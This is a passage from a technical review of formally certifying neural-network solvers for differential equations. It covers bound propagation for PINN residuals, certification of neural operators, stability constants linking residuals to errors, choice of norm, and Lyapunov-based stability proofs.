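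At each layer, the method reuses the linear bounds from the initial CROWN pass instead of tracing every quantity back to the inputs again. Computation therefore grows linearly with the number of layers rather than quadratically, but the resulting bounds are slightly looser.

On the whole domain the result is far too loose to be useful, so the method cuts the domain into pieces:

1. It evaluates the residual at random points to estimate its true maximum and minimum.
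2. It picks the piece whose certified limits lie farthest outside those estimates.
3. It cuts that piece into four and bounds each part again.

The certified limit for the whole domain is the worst limit among the pieces. The random points affect only where the domain is cut, so an unlucky sample slows the search but can't make the certificate wrong. The cuts cluster in certain parts of the domain, and a uniform grid fine enough for those parts would do unnecessary computation elsewhere.

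### Certified limits and runtimes

Eiras and colleagues certified four PINNs on a laptop, allowing up to two million cuts for each residual. The four equations were Burgers' equation, the diffusion–sorption equation, Schrödinger's equation, which describes quantum waves, and the Allen–Cahn equation, which describes how metals separate in an alloy. The table shows squared residuals.

| Equation | Highest of 10,000 samples | Highest of a million samples | Certified upper limit | Time to certify |
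|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burgers | 0.00123 | 0.0180 | 0.103 | 3.2 days |
| Schrödinger | 0.000728 | 0.000767 | 0.00555 | 14 days |
| Allen–Cahn | 10.74 | 10.76 | 10.84 | 7.8 days |
| Diffusion–sorption | 0.00110 | 21.09 | 21.34 | 28 days |

The true maximum lies between the highest sampled value and the certified limit. After taking square roots, the largest Burgers residual is between 0.13 and 0.32, and the largest Allen–Cahn residual is between 3.28 and 3.29. The Allen–Cahn limit is very tight, but the network violates its equation badly somewhere in the domain. A single sample is enough to prove that violation, and the certificate proves that the residual is not much larger at any other point.

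We can't rank the four networks by these numbers, because multiplying an equation by 10 leaves its solutions the same but makes every residual ten times larger. A tolerance only makes sense relative to the size of the equation's terms.

Certifying the initial and boundary conditions took far less computing time, from 0.2 seconds to 40 minutes each. For Burgers' equation, the certificates show that the network's starting velocity is within about 0.0016 of the prescribed value everywhere, and that the velocity at the ends never exceeds 0.001. The diffusion–sorption network has a certified initial error of exactly zero.

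Bounding the residual is slow because it requires bounding second derivatives through many layers. After 10,000 seconds on the Burgers network, which has eight hidden layers of 20 neurons, ∂-CROWN had proved only that the squared residual is at most 13.0. Lowering this bound to 0.103 took 28 times as long. In the same 10,000 seconds, interval arithmetic processed many more pieces of the domain than ∂-CROWN but gave a much looser bound of 2,780. LiRPA, a general tool that traces linear bounds back to the input from every layer, processed fewer pieces than ∂-CROWN and gave a bound of 178. Eiras and colleagues expect larger networks and equations with higher derivatives to be harder still.

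Training a network on points that an attack has moved towards larger residuals can make the proof easier. For the Burgers problem, a network trained this way had a certified squared residual of 0.0239 after 125,000 cuts, compared with 0.103 after two million for the ordinary network. Its certified squared initial error was about three times larger than the ordinary network's, but still below 0.00001. Attempts to use this kind of training for Schrödinger's equation did not work reliably.

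Speed is one of the main reasons to use a PINN. Eiras and colleagues quote 59.83 seconds for a conventional solver on the diffusion–sorption problem and 0.0027 seconds for the PINN. The solver could have run about 40,000 times in the 28 days that certification took, although the timings come from different machines. An ordinary PINN also solves only one problem, so if the starting concentration changes, we have to train and certify a new network.

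### Maximum and average residuals

∂-CROWN bounds the largest residual, whereas many results about differential equations use an integral of the squared residual, which reflects the residual's average size. These can differ greatly. For example, if the squared residual is 21 on one part in 100,000 of the domain and 0.001 elsewhere, its average is only about 0.0012.

Certifying the average requires proven bounds on an integral, because an average over sampled points, like a maximum over them, misses what happens between the points. Gründler and colleagues compute lower and upper bounds on the integrand in each box, multiply them by the box's volume, and add up the lower and upper bounds separately. They then split the boxes that contribute most to the difference between the two totals. Earlier methods of this kind relied on the piecewise polynomial solutions that conventional solvers produce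 and did not extend to neural networks.

Haugen and colleagues use the integrand's value at the centre of each box and add a bound on how far the integrand can differ from that value within the box. This bound requires one more derivative than the integrand contains, so the residual of the heat equation, which has second derivatives, requires bounds on third derivatives. In a simpler test, they proved that the integral of the square of a network trained on the heat equation is within 0.033 of 1.354.

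### Networks that map functions to functions

A neural operator takes a whole function as input, such as the forces acting on a material or the initial state of a fluid, and returns the solution as another function, so it doesn't need retraining for each problem. In a Fourier neural operator, each layer splits a function into waves, multiplies the low-frequency waves by learned numbers, discards the high-frequency ones and adds the results together. It also applies weights and an activation function separately at every position.

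A computer stores the input function as values on a grid, and an ordinary verifier treats those values as a list of numbers. Hsiang, George and Anandkumar (2026), in *Function-Space Certification for Neural Operators*, give a counterexample in which this fails. The grid has eight points, x = 0, 1/8, …, 7/8, and the two inputs are

a(x) = sin(2πx) and b(x) = sin(2πx) + 0.1(1 − cos(16πx)).

At every grid point, cos(16πx) equals 1, so the added part is zero and the two inputs agree. Halfway between grid points, they differ by 0.2. The operator in the example keeps the average of a function, halves its slowest wave and removes all the others. It therefore keeps the constant 0.1 in the added part and removes the fast wave, so the outputs are 0.5 sin(2πx) and 0.5 sin(2πx) + 0.1. They differ by 0.1 everywhere, including at the eight grid points.

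A program that uses only the grid receives the same eight numbers both times, so it returns the same output. A verifier would correctly prove that the program's output doesn't change, but that conclusion is false for the operator on functions. Sixteen points would reveal this change but miss 0.1(1 − cos(32πx)).

Limiting the slope of a change limits how large it can get between grid points. On the eight-point grid, every position is within 1/16 of a grid point, so a change that is zero at all the grid points and has a slope of at most 1 can't exceed 1/16 in between. The change in the counterexample reaches 0.2 because its slope is as high as 5. Hsiang and colleagues therefore describe the allowed inputs by a lower function, an upper function and a maximum slope.

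### Propagating functions as bounds

Their method also computes a lower and an upper function for the output of every layer. The simpler, interval-based version stores a range of values at each of many points and a range of slopes for the cell that follows each point. The slope limits extend the bounds from each point across its cell, so the bounds hold at every position.

The difficult step is the wave layer, which computes an integral,

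y(x) = b + ∫ κ(x − s) z(s) ds,

where z is the incoming function and κ is a learned kernel. To get an upper limit on y, the method uses the upper limit on z where κ is positive and the lower limit where κ is negative. It then has to compute the integral with a guaranteed error. If the integrand has a slope of at most M on an interval of length 1, and we cut the interval into Q cells, their rule is wrong by at most 0.128M/Q. With a slope of 10 and about a million cells, the error is at most 0.0000013. For smooth integrands, they use a rule whose error shrinks much faster as the number of points per cell increases.

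A second version carries linear bounds, as CROWN does, so it tracks how the output at one position depends on the input at every other position. For an operator for the one-dimensional Poisson equation, it gave a proven bound of 0.00047 on the range of the output under input changes of 0.001. This bound is 4.9 times the widest range found by sampling. The calculation took half an hour, while a slightly tighter certificate that covers only the grid took less than a second.

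In two dimensions, linear bounds needed too much computation, so a refined interval method replaced them. For Burgers' equation, this method gave a range of 0.025, compared with 4.2 for ordinary CROWN on the grid. The refinement uses a linear approximation to the operator, and much of the difference comes from this rather than from the step from grids to functions.

The two kinds of certificate also cover different objects. Function-space certification covers an ideal operator that computes its integrals exactly. The program people run replaces those integrals with sums over a grid, so its output can differ slightly.

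### Residuals of neural operators

For residuals, Hsiang and colleagues fix one input function and bound the derivatives of the resulting output. The wave layers make this easier than for a PINN. We can differentiate y by differentiating only the kernel, which gives y″(x) = ∫ κ″(x − s) z(s) ds, since the added term b is constant. The kernel is a finite sum of waves, whose derivatives we can write down exactly. The activations still require the chain rule, and the tested networks use tanh rather than ReLU.

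| Equation | Quantity | Certified upper limit | Gap between upper and lower limits | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisson, one dimension | Maximum residual | 0.1105 | 0.00001 | 29 s |
| Helmholtz | Maximum residual | 0.2833 | 0.0006 | 38 s |
| Poisson, two dimensions | Maximum residual | 2.935 | 0.0011 | 533 s |
| Burgers | Root-mean-square residual | 0.2703 | 0.0035 | 378 s |

The Poisson equation can describe the electric potential around charges, and the Helmholtz equation describes waves of a single frequency. The limits are much closer together than those for the PINNs and took minutes instead of days to compute. But these operators have only one or two wave layers, and the calculations ran on a powerful graphics processor rather than a laptop. For Burgers' equation, the table also gives an average, which could hide a narrow peak.

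Each of these certificates covers one input function. An operator is useful because it can solve thousands of problems quickly, but each problem would need its own residual certificate. This could still be practical where a wrong answer has serious consequences and half a minute of checking is acceptable.

Certified residuals can also show when a simulation breaks down. Hsiang and colleagues trained an operator on the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation, a model of chaotic flow with a fourth derivative. The operator predicts the state 0.1 time units ahead, and they fed each prediction back in as the next input, 25 times. The certified residual stayed below 10 for eight steps, then rose to about 100,000 between the ninth and eleventh steps. The upper and lower limits on the maximum residual stayed within 4 per cent of each other, so loose bounds did not cause the rise.

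The predicted flow still had a moderate size at that stage, and a plot of it might not have looked alarming. A small ripple can produce such a residual. For example, the fourth derivative of 0.001 sin(100x) reaches 100,000.

### What was certified about the weather model

The largest network in these experiments is a weather model with 572.5 million weights, trained on decades of reconstructed global weather. It predicts 73 atmospheric variables six hours ahead on a quarter-degree grid. Hsiang and colleagues proved one bound on its predictions. For one fixed input, the predicted air temperature two metres above the ground at 5 p.m. on 15 July 2023 is at most 47.240 °C everywhere in a latitude-longitude rectangle around California.

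The highest sampled prediction was 47.194 °C, so the proof rules out any spike between the sampled points that exceeds this by more than 0.046 °C. The proof took 3.64 hours. The method needs an input function defined everywhere, but the input data are measurements on a grid, so a smooth function was first fitted to them. The certificate covers only that function, not other ways of filling in the values between grid points.

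It therefore doesn't establish that the forecast was accurate, that the model obeys any law of physics, or that a slightly different input would give a similar temperature. Hsiang and colleagues explain that a residual certificate needs a known equation, and the model learned from data without one. They did not certify the model's response to changed inputs because those bounds loosen exponentially with depth and the model has eight layers.

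### Laws that hold by construction

Some laws need no certificate of this kind, because we can choose a formula that satisfies them whatever the weights are. In two dimensions, an incompressible fluid has to satisfy ∂v₁/∂x + ∂v₂/∂y = 0, which means that as much fluid flows into any small area as flows out. If a smooth network computes a single function ψ, called a stream function, and we set

v₁ = ∂ψ/∂y and v₂ = −∂ψ/∂x,

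the sum becomes ∂²ψ/∂x∂y − ∂²ψ/∂y∂x. This is zero because the order of differentiation doesn't matter. Training can change ψ in any way without breaking the law.

Similarly, a network that predicts forces directly might learn an extra swirling part, (−0.01y, 0.01x). An object carried around a circle of radius 1 would gain 0.063 units of energy from this part on every lap. If the network instead predicts an energy E and we compute the force as −∇E, the total work around any closed loop is exactly zero.

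We can also build in initial and boundary conditions. For any smooth network N, the formula

u(x, t) = −sin(πx) + t(1 − x²)N(x, t)

has the right starting velocity in the Burgers problem and is zero at both ends. It satisfies the first two conditions of Eiras and colleagues exactly and leaves only the residual. This removes those errors but saves little computing time, since the residual took days and the other conditions took minutes.

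The residual is harder to remove. To build in a law, we need a formula that covers its solutions and still leaves something to learn. Some simple equations have one. For example, every sum of terms aₖ e^(−κk²t) sin(kx) satisfies the heat equation, so we could learn the coefficients aₖ and check only the initial and boundary errors. We have no such formula for most nonlinear equations, including those for realistic fluid flow. A flow derived from a stream function conserves the amount of fluid exactly, but we still have to check whether its acceleration matches the forces on it.

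These constructions guarantee only the law built into them. For example, a stream function that is zero everywhere describes a fluid at rest, which satisfies incompressibility but may not match the real flow. The guarantee also depends on exact derivatives. If a program estimates the force from energy differences between nearby positions, or advances the simulation in finite time steps, the energy can drift even though the formula conserves it.

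Building in a law that the real system doesn't obey causes a permanent error. Friction takes energy out of a moving machine, and no force of the form −∇E that depends only on position can reproduce this loss. A network that predicts forces directly could learn the friction from data, but its energy balance would need a separate check.

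## Does a small certified residual mean that the solution is accurate?

A certified residual limits how far a network's output is from satisfying its equation, but users usually want to know how far that output is from the true solution. How tightly the residual limits this error depends on the equation. A residual of 0.08 guarantees an error of at most 0.01 for one simple equation but allows an error of 2 for another.

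### From the residual to the error

Suppose the equation is linear, and write it as Au = a, where a is known and A stands for the derivatives and other operations applied to u. A network's output v satisfies Av = a + r, where r is its residual. If we subtract the first equation from the second, the error e = v − u satisfies

Ae = r.

The error therefore solves the original equation with the residual r in place of a. We have a certified bound on r, even though we don't know u.

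We could solve this new equation for e, but that would take about as much computation as solving the original one. A stability constant avoids this. It is a number C, proved once for the equation and its domain, such that every possible residual satisfies

largest error ≤ C × largest residual + error at the boundary.

The constant C also accounts for how we write the equation. Multiplying the equation by 10 makes the residual ten times larger but C ten times smaller, so their product stays the same.

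### The same residual in two equations

The equation −u″ = a on the interval from 0 to 1 describes the sag of a stretched string under a load a. Suppose an approximate solution has a residual r of size at most ε, and each of its end values is wrong by at most b. Its error e satisfies −e″ = r. The parabola p(x) = ½εx(1 − x) satisfies −p″ = ε and is zero at both ends. The second derivative of p − e is r − ε, which is never positive, so the graph of p − e stays on or above the straight line between its end points. Both end values of p − e are at least −b, so e is at most p + b. The same argument for −e gives |e| ≤ p + b.

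The parabola peaks at ε/8 in the middle of the interval, so the stability constant is 1/8. A residual of at most 0.08 therefore guarantees an error of at most 0.01 plus the boundary error. The stability constant can't be smaller, because a residual of 0.08 everywhere with no boundary error produces an error of exactly 0.01 in the middle.

*Rigorous Error Certification for Neural PDE Solvers* (Mukherjee, Fitzsimmons and colleagues, 2026) uses a general version of this result for equations of the form Δu + cu = F, where Δu is the sum of the second derivatives of u in each direction and c is never positive. If the domain has n dimensions and fits inside a ball of radius R, the constant is R²/(2n). For the interval above, R is ½ and n is 1, which gives 1/8 again. The unit square has the same constant.

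The condition on c excludes the Helmholtz equation, −u″ − κ²u = a, which describes vibrations at a single frequency. Suppose κ = 6.28, u has period 1, and the residual is 0.08 cos(2πx). The error is then A cos(2πx), and substituting it into the equation gives A(4π² − κ²) = 0.08. The term in parentheses is 39.478 − 39.438 = 0.040, so A is about 2.

The error is large because the equation is close to resonance. With κ = 3, the same residual would give an error of only 0.0026. With κ exactly 2π, any multiple of cos(2πx) solves the equation with a = 0, so a network could have zero residual and still be wrong by any amount. Hsiang and colleagues certified a residual of 0.2833 for a Helmholtz operator, but we can't judge the operator's accuracy from that number without also knowing how close its equation is to resonance.

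The error also depends on the shape of the residual. With κ = 6.28, a residual of 0.08 cos(4πx) gives an error of 0.0007, about 3,000 times smaller than the error from a residual of 0.08 cos(2πx). If a certificate limits only the size of the residual, the error bound has to hold for the worst shape.

### Errors that grow with time

For a system that evolves in time, u′ = F(u), an early error can grow later. The network's output satisfies v′ = F(v) + r, so the error satisfies e′ = F(v) − F(u) + r. Let L be the Lipschitz constant of F, which is a property of the equation and not of the network. Then |e| grows at a rate of at most L|e| + ε, where ε is the certified limit on the residual. Grönwall's inequality turns this limit on the rate into a limit on the error at time T:

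|e(T)| ≤ |e(0)| exp(LT) + (ε/L)(exp(LT) − 1).

If the starting value is exact, ε is 0.01 and T is 5, the bound is 1.47 for L = 1 and 0.22 for L = 0.5. To guarantee an error of 0.01 with L = 1, we would need a residual below 0.00007.

For u′ = u, a constant residual of 0.01 produces the largest error the inequality allows. For u′ = −u, the Lipschitz constant L is also 1, but errors decay, so the same residual gives an error of 0.0099 at T = 5, about 148 times smaller than the bound. Mukherjee and colleagues warn that the inequality is rarely useful except over very short times. With L = 5 and T = 2, it already allows an initial error to grow by a factor of 22,000.

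They reduce this growth by dividing time into short steps, enclosing the solution in a small region at each step and using separate constants for each pair of variables. They tested this up to T = 1 on the Van der Pol equation, which models an electrical oscillator. In the mildest case, the larger of the two variables' bounds was 0.0169, about 54 times the difference from an accurate numerical solution. In the case with the fastest changes, it was 0.232, about 190 times the difference.

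Huseynov, Ahmadova and Bashirov (2026), in *Reliable Error Estimation for PINNs*, replace L with a constant that distinguishes growth from decay. Only the part of e′ that points along e changes the error's length. They therefore look for a number μ such that

(F(v) − F(u)) · (v − u) ≤ μ|v − u|²

for all u and v in the region where the system operates. This one-sided Lipschitz constant is never larger than L, and it can be negative. It takes the place of L in the error bound. For u′ = −u, μ is −1, and the bound becomes 0.0099, which is exactly the error.

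The two bounds differ most for systems that oscillate. In one test, two variables followed u′ = Au + g(t), where A had rows (0.35, −20) and (20, 0.35). The ±20 entries rotate the error without changing its size, so μ is 0.35, while L is 20.003. The trained network's final error was 0.000568. The one-sided bound was 0.0226, about 40 times the actual error, and the Lipschitz bound was 57 million.

For a nonlinear equation, the constant μ usually holds only in a limited region, and the proof requires both the network's path and the unknown true path to stay there. The error bound can help show that they do. If a tube around the network's path, with the bound as its radius, lies inside the region, then the true path would have to leave the tube before leaving the region, and the bound rules that out.

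Similar bounds exist for equations in space and time. Huseynov and colleagues credit Hillebrecht and Unger with one of the first rigorous schemes of this kind for PINNs, covering the heat, transport and Navier–Stokes equations. It derives an upper limit on the error from the size of the residual and a known stability estimate for each equation.

The equation determines how errors change over time. Suppose the root-mean-square residual is always 0.01 and the initial and boundary values are exact. For the heat equation with κ = 1 on a rod of length 1, errors decay at a rate of at least π², so the root-mean-square error never exceeds 0.01/π², about 0.001. The transport equation only moves a profile along, so existing errors keep their size while the residual adds new ones, and the upper bound on the root-mean-square error rises steadily to 0.05 after five units of time.

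### Proving that a network is wrong

A large upper bound may mean that the network is inaccurate or only that the bound is loose. A lower bound can settle the question, because it proves that the error is at least a certain size. Huseynov and colleagues derive one from the opposite inequality,

(F(v) − F(u)) · (v − u) ≥ ℓ|v − u|².

If ℓ is positive, the system pushes nearby states apart, so an initial error has to grow unless the residual cancels it. With a residual of at most ε, the final error is at least

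|e(0)| exp(ℓT) − (ε/ℓ)(exp(ℓT) − 1).

For ε = 0.01 and ℓ = 1, this is positive for every T if the initial error is 0.01 or more. In a test on a system that spirals outwards, the final error was 0.0386, and the bounds proved that it lay between 0.0330 and 0.0601. The upper bound from the Lipschitz constant was 22.7.

This lower bound gives no information if the initial condition is built into the network, because |e(0)| is then zero. It usually doesn't help when the system damps errors either. If we know only the size of the residual, we can't rule out that its effects at different times cancel.

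For linear systems, Huseynov and colleagues also use the residual's direction. They add up its effects over time with the exact formula for the error and take the largest error in any single variable as the lower bound. In a system of 96 variables that decay at rates from 1 to 10,000, the final error was 1.19 × 10⁻⁸ and the lower bound was 66.5 per cent of it. The upper bound, 6.51 × 10⁻⁵, was about 5,500 times the error, partly because it assumes the slowest decay rate for every variable.

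### How close the bounds are to the errors

Mukherjee and colleagues certified complete error bounds for several equations. Most of their networks were extreme learning machines, which keep random hidden-layer weights fixed and train only the output layer. The Allen–Cahn network was an ordinary PINN. The table compares each bound with the difference between the network and the exact solution or, for Allen–Cahn, a numerical solution.

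| Equation | Certified residual | Certified error bound | Reference error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisson, two dimensions | 0.0321 | 0.00403 | 0.00180 |
| Heat, one dimension | 0.00316 | 0.00745 | 0.00266 |
| Wave, one dimension | 0.0000719 | 0.000465 | 0.000251 |
| Allen–Cahn, one dimension | 0.000659 | 0.0409 | 0.0219 |

The Allen–Cahn residual is almost 50 times smaller than the Poisson residual, but its error bound is ten times larger. Most of this bound comes from the initial condition, which the network misses by up to 0.0228, so reducing the residual further would hardly lower the bound.

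All four bounds are less than three times the reference error. However, the paper lists computing times of 951 to 1,604 seconds for three of the reference errors, alongside the times for certifying the residuals. This suggests that those three reference errors are certified upper limits, in which case the true errors could be smaller and the bounds looser than they appear.

An error bound may need more than a certified residual. For the wave equation, the bound also depends on the slope of the initial error and on the first and second time derivatives of the boundary error. Each needs its own certificate, because a small ripple at the boundary can send a steep wave into the domain.

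An error bound exceeds the true error partly because the certified residual is usually larger than the true one, and partly because the stability constant assumes the residual has the worst possible shape. In the string equation, a residual of 0.08 sin(10πx) gives a maximum error of 0.08/(10π)², or about 0.00008, while the certified error bound is still 0.01. The string averages out rapid changes in load, but a bound based only on the largest residual doesn't include this effect.

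The constant may also be larger than necessary because of the method used to prove the bound. For the heat equation, Mukherjee and colleagues use a constant equal to the duration T, so their bound keeps growing with time. But on a rod of length 1 with κ = 1, the parabola from the string example shows that the error can never exceed ε/8 when the initial and boundary values are exact. At T = 10, their constant is therefore 80 times too large for this rod.

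### The choice of norm

A norm measures the size of a function. The maximum norm is the function's largest absolute value, while the L² norm is the square root of the integral of its square. An error bound holds only for the norm in which it was proved. A solution with a small L² error can still have a large error in a narrow region, just as a small average residual can include large residuals in a narrow region.

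Using an average instead of the largest value can make the bound much tighter. For the heat equation, Mukherjee and colleagues first derived an L² error bound of 0.00745 from the largest values of the residual and the other errors. Certifying integrals of the squared errors lowered the bound to 0.00363 but increased the time needed to certify the residual from 2,042 to 3,947 seconds.

For Burgers' equation, the choice of norm decides whether there is a useful bound at all. If we subtract the true equation from the network's, the error satisfies

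e_t + u e_x + v_x e = ν e_xx + r.

Where |e| is largest inside the domain, e_x is zero and viscosity can only reduce the error. Apart from the residual's contribution, the largest error therefore grows at a rate of at most −v_x. This rate depends on the slope of the network, not the slope of the unknown solution, so certifying the network's input gradient gives the growth rate needed for Grönwall's inequality.

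The slope is very steep where fast fluid meets slow fluid. A steady front between velocities of 1 and −1 has the profile −tanh(x/(2ν)), and with ν = 0.01/π its steepest slope is −157. An error growing at a rate of 157 could increase by a factor of more than six million in 0.1 units of time. Eiras and colleagues certified a residual of at most 0.32 for their Burgers network, so this argument gives no useful limit on the network's largest error.

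The average error behaves much better. We can also write the equation for the error as

e_t + (½(u + v)e)_x = ν e_xx + r.

The second term only moves error around, and viscosity can't increase the total absolute error. If the boundary values are exact, the average absolute error therefore grows at a rate no greater than the average absolute residual. After one unit of time, the error is at most about 0.32. This bound is about a third of the fluid's top initial speed, but a certificate for the average residual might lower the bound considerably.

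Ernst, Rekatsinas and Urban (2025), in *A Posteriori Certification of PDE Approximations with Particular Application to Neural Networks*, argue for measuring the error in the norm that suits the equation. For the string with fixed ends, this is the L² norm of the slope of the error, which corresponds to the energy stored in the string. To find a matching norm for the residual, we multiply −e″ = r by a test function w that is zero at both ends, and integrate by parts:

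∫ e′w′ dx = ∫ r w dx.

The dual norm of the residual is the largest value of the right side over all test functions w whose slope has an L² norm of 1. The left side is largest when w is a positive multiple of e, and then equals the L² norm of e′. So the dual norm of the residual equals the energy norm of the error.

The ordinary L² norm of the residual has no such exact relation to the error. The residual 0.08 sin(kπx) has an L² norm of 0.057 for every k, but the energy error is 0.018 for k = 1 and 0.00018 for k = 100. A network whose output has a small, high-frequency ripple can therefore have a large residual and still be accurate.

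For more general equations, the error lies between c and C times the dual norm of the residual, where c and C are constants that depend on the equation. For steady heat flow through a material whose conductivity varies between 0.1 and 1, c is 1 and C is 10, so the error is at least the dual norm and at most ten times the dual norm.

The dual norm is hard to compute because it is a maximum over infinitely many test functions. Finding the function that attains this maximum means solving another equation on the same domain, which may have a complicated shape. Ernst and colleagues avoid this by working on two simpler shapes, one inside the domain, which gives a lower bound on the error, and one containing the domain, which gives an upper bound. Their method requires only the network's residual and a way to tell which points belong to the domain.

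This flexibility makes a strict proof harder. A computer can search only a limited set of test functions, which can make the maximum too low but never too high. It must also integrate the residual numerically. A rigorous upper bound requires bounds on the errors from both steps. For the integral, we can use certified bounds like those of Gründler and colleagues.

### When small residuals at points are enough

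Most PINNs have a small residual at the points used in training, but no certified residual. Mukherjee and colleagues ask when a small residual at those points is enough for a sequence of networks to approach the true solution as the number of points increases. It isn't always enough, because each new network could satisfy the equation at every training point and still be wrong between them.

The missing condition is compactness. A set of functions is compact if every sequence in it has a subsequence that converges to a member of the set. Mukherjee and colleagues prove that if the equation has one solution and the residual depends continuously on the candidate function, a sequence of networks converges to the solution exactly when its true residuals shrink to zero and it stays within a compact set. When convergence concerns only the networks' values, putting one limit on all their Lipschitz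 constants and fixing their value at one point is enough to keep them within a compact set. The researchers propose adding a penalty to the training loss for exceeding this limit.

For a differential equation, a limit on the slope is not enough, because the residual depends on derivatives as well as values. Take the equation u′ = 0 with u(0) = 0, whose solution is zero everywhere, and consider

v(x) = x − sin(2πnx)/(2πn).

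This is a smooth staircase. Its slope, 1 − cos(2πnx), is zero at every multiple of 1/n, so training points placed there all have zero residual. It starts at zero and its slope never exceeds 2, so it passes the test for Lipschitz constants however large n is, but it has risen to 1 by x = 1.

A curvature bound excludes the staircase, whose curvature reaches 2πn. If the slope is zero at training points a distance h apart and the curvature is at most K, the slope between those points can't exceed Kh/2. The value at x = 1 is then also at most Kh/2, which is 0.025 for K = 5 and h = 0.01. For equations in time, Mukherjee and colleagues accordingly measure closeness by first derivatives as well as values. For equations with second derivatives, such as the heat equation, the same argument requires a bound on the third derivative.

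They also checked whether Lipschitz constants stay bounded in practice. For the heat equation in three dimensions, they increased the width of an extreme learning machine from 800 to 6,400 neurons, and the upper bound on its Lipschitz constant fell from 5,357 to 204. This is encouraging for one equation and one type of network, but it doesn't prove that the constants stay bounded in general or cover higher derivatives.

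Compactness guarantees eventual convergence, but we still need a stability constant to bound the error of any particular network. If the residual is certified over the whole domain, the error is at most the stability constant times the certified residual, so we no longer need compactness.

### Checking each network after training

Ideally, a theorem would guarantee a network's accuracy before training. Some theorems do bound a PINN's error by its training error, the number of training points and a stability constant. Ernst and colleagues object that these bounds help only if training reaches a low error, which is hard to ensure in practice. Mukherjee and colleagues add that Mishra and Molinaro's bounds of this kind can't be computed because they depend on the unknown solution. Haugen and colleagues go further and argue that no algorithm can guarantee successful training in general.

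We compute an a posteriori bound after training, so its validity doesn't depend on how training went. If the optimiser stopped too early or the training points were badly placed, the residual certificate will be large but still correct. The separate terms of the bound also show what to improve. For the Allen–Cahn network, for example, it would make sense to train more heavily on the initial condition.

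Training can also reduce the bound directly. For the oscillating system with L = 20.003, Huseynov and colleagues continued training the same network in three ways. Adding the one-sided error bound to the training loss gave a final error of 0.000568, compared with 0.00443 for ordinary training. Adding the Lipschitz bound instead gave 0.00979, worse than ordinary training. The Lipschitz bound weights early residuals as if they would grow at a rate of 20, when the real growth rate is 0.35. The researchers don't use the lower bound in training, because a network could increase it by making its initial error larger.

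The final bound is rigorous only if its inputs are. Huseynov and colleagues integrate the effect of the residual numerically and give a formula for the integration error, which depends on derivatives of the residual limit. They call the result "conditionally rigorous" if those derivatives are only estimates from samples. If the starting values or the forcing change, we need a new residual certificate but can often reuse the stability constant, since it doesn't depend on them when the equation is linear. For a nonlinear equation such as Burgers' equation, the growth rate changes with the solution, so we have to bound it again.

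## How do slope and curvature bounds support stability proofs for learned controllers and simulators?

Engineers use a Lyapunov function to prove that a drone will hover steadily for as long as its controller runs. This is an energy-like function of the system's state that keeps decreasing until the system settles. For example, a ball rolling in a bowl loses energy to friction, so we know without calculating its path that it will come to rest at the bottom. An error bound for a simulation usually grows with time, so it can't show that the drone will keep hovering steadily for that long.

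### The conditions on a Lyapunov function

Let x be the state of the system, such as the angles and speeds of a robot arm's joints, and let x′ = f(x) describe how it changes while the controller is running. The system should settle at the equilibrium x = 0, where f(0) = 0. A Lyapunov function V is zero at the equilibrium, positive at every other state in a region, and satisfies

∇V(x)·f(x) < 0 for every x ≠ 0 in the region.

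By the chain rule, the left side is the rate at which V changes as the system moves. Suppose the set of all states with V ≤ c lies inside the region. A trajectory that starts in this set can never leave it, because V would have to rise above c. The trajectory must also approach the equilibrium, because V falls everywhere else in the set.

Any function that meets these conditions works, so a learned V doesn't have to match a single correct function. But the proof depends on V's gradient, so accurate values are not enough. For the system x′ = −x, the function V = ½x² changes at a rate of −x². If we add the earlier ripple, 0.01 sin(1000x), to V, the rate becomes −x² − 10x cos(1000x). This rate is positive at some states arbitrarily close to the equilibrium, so the proof fails.

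### From checked states to a whole region

We can check the rate at finitely many states and extend each check to a ball, as LipVor does for monotonicity. If the rate is −s at a checked state and its Lipschitz constant is R, it stays negative at every distance below s/R. The product rule gives

R ≤ KF + L·L_f,

where K is a curvature bound on V, L is the Lipschitz constant of V, F is the largest size of f, and L_f is the Lipschitz constant of f. Even this simple check therefore needs a curvature bound on V, which rules out ReLUs in that network. The controller can still use ReLUs, because only its Lipschitz constant enters the formula, through L_f.

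For the system x′ = −x + x², with x between −0.5 and 0.5, V = ½x² changes at the rate −x² + x³, and the formula gives R = 1 × 0.75 + 0.5 × 2 = 1.75. A check at x = 0.5 covers a radius of 0.071, a check at 0.1 covers 0.0051, and a check at 0.01 covers only 0.000057.

### The gap at the equilibrium

The balls shrink so fast because both ∇V and f are zero at the equilibrium. If we halve the distance to the equilibrium, both roughly halve, and their product falls to about a quarter. In the example, we need about 90 checks to cover the states from 0.01 to 0.5, and about 880 to cover those from 0.001 to 0.5. With n state variables, getting ten times closer takes about 10ⁿ times as many checks, and no finite number reaches the equilibrium. Recomputing R for each small neighbourhood helps, because the balls then shrink in proportion to the distance instead of its square, but we would still need infinitely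 many.

Higher derivatives close the gap. Write g for the rate. At the equilibrium, g and its gradient are both zero. Suppose the Hessian of g there is at most −λ in every direction, and the third derivative of g is at most M in size throughout the region. Taylor's theorem then gives

g(x) ≤ −½λ|x|² + ⅙M|x|³,

which is negative for 0 < |x| < 3λ/M. In the example, λ is 2 and M is 6, so one calculation at the equilibrium proves that the rate is negative for every x between −1 and 1 except zero. This is the best possible result, because the system has a second equilibrium at x = 1, where the rate is zero again.

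The stability argument requires ∇V(0) to be exactly zero, which training doesn't ensure. If a network learns V(x) = ½x² + 0.001x for the system x′ = −x, V increases along trajectories while x is between −0.001 and 0. Jun Liu (2026), in *Verifiable Error Bounds for Physics-Informed Neural Network Solutions*, corrects this after training by subtracting V(0) + ∇V(0)·x from the network's output.

The method also needs derivatives of V up to fourth order, because it uses the third derivative of the rate, which already contains the gradient of V. Liu avoids the fourth derivatives by checking a second derivative throughout a small ball instead of at a single point.

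### Lyapunov functions from an equation

Like the PINNs in earlier sections, Liu's networks are trained to satisfy an equation, in this case ∇V(x)·f(x) = −ω(x), where ω is a chosen function that is positive away from the equilibrium, such as |x|². The solution V(x) is the integral of ω over time along the trajectory from x to the equilibrium. An approximate solution has the residual r(x) = ∇V(x)·f(x) + ω(x).

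If |r(x)| ≤ εω(x), with ε below 1, throughout a region that trajectories never leave, the relative error in V is at most ε. This is because the residual summed along a trajectory equals the error in V, and that sum can't exceed ε times the true V, which is the sum of ω along the same trajectory. In the example above, with ω = x², the function ½x² has a residual of x³, so ε is 0.5 for x between −0.5 and 0.5. At x = 0.5, the true solution is 0.193 and the approximation is 0.125, an error of 35 per cent.

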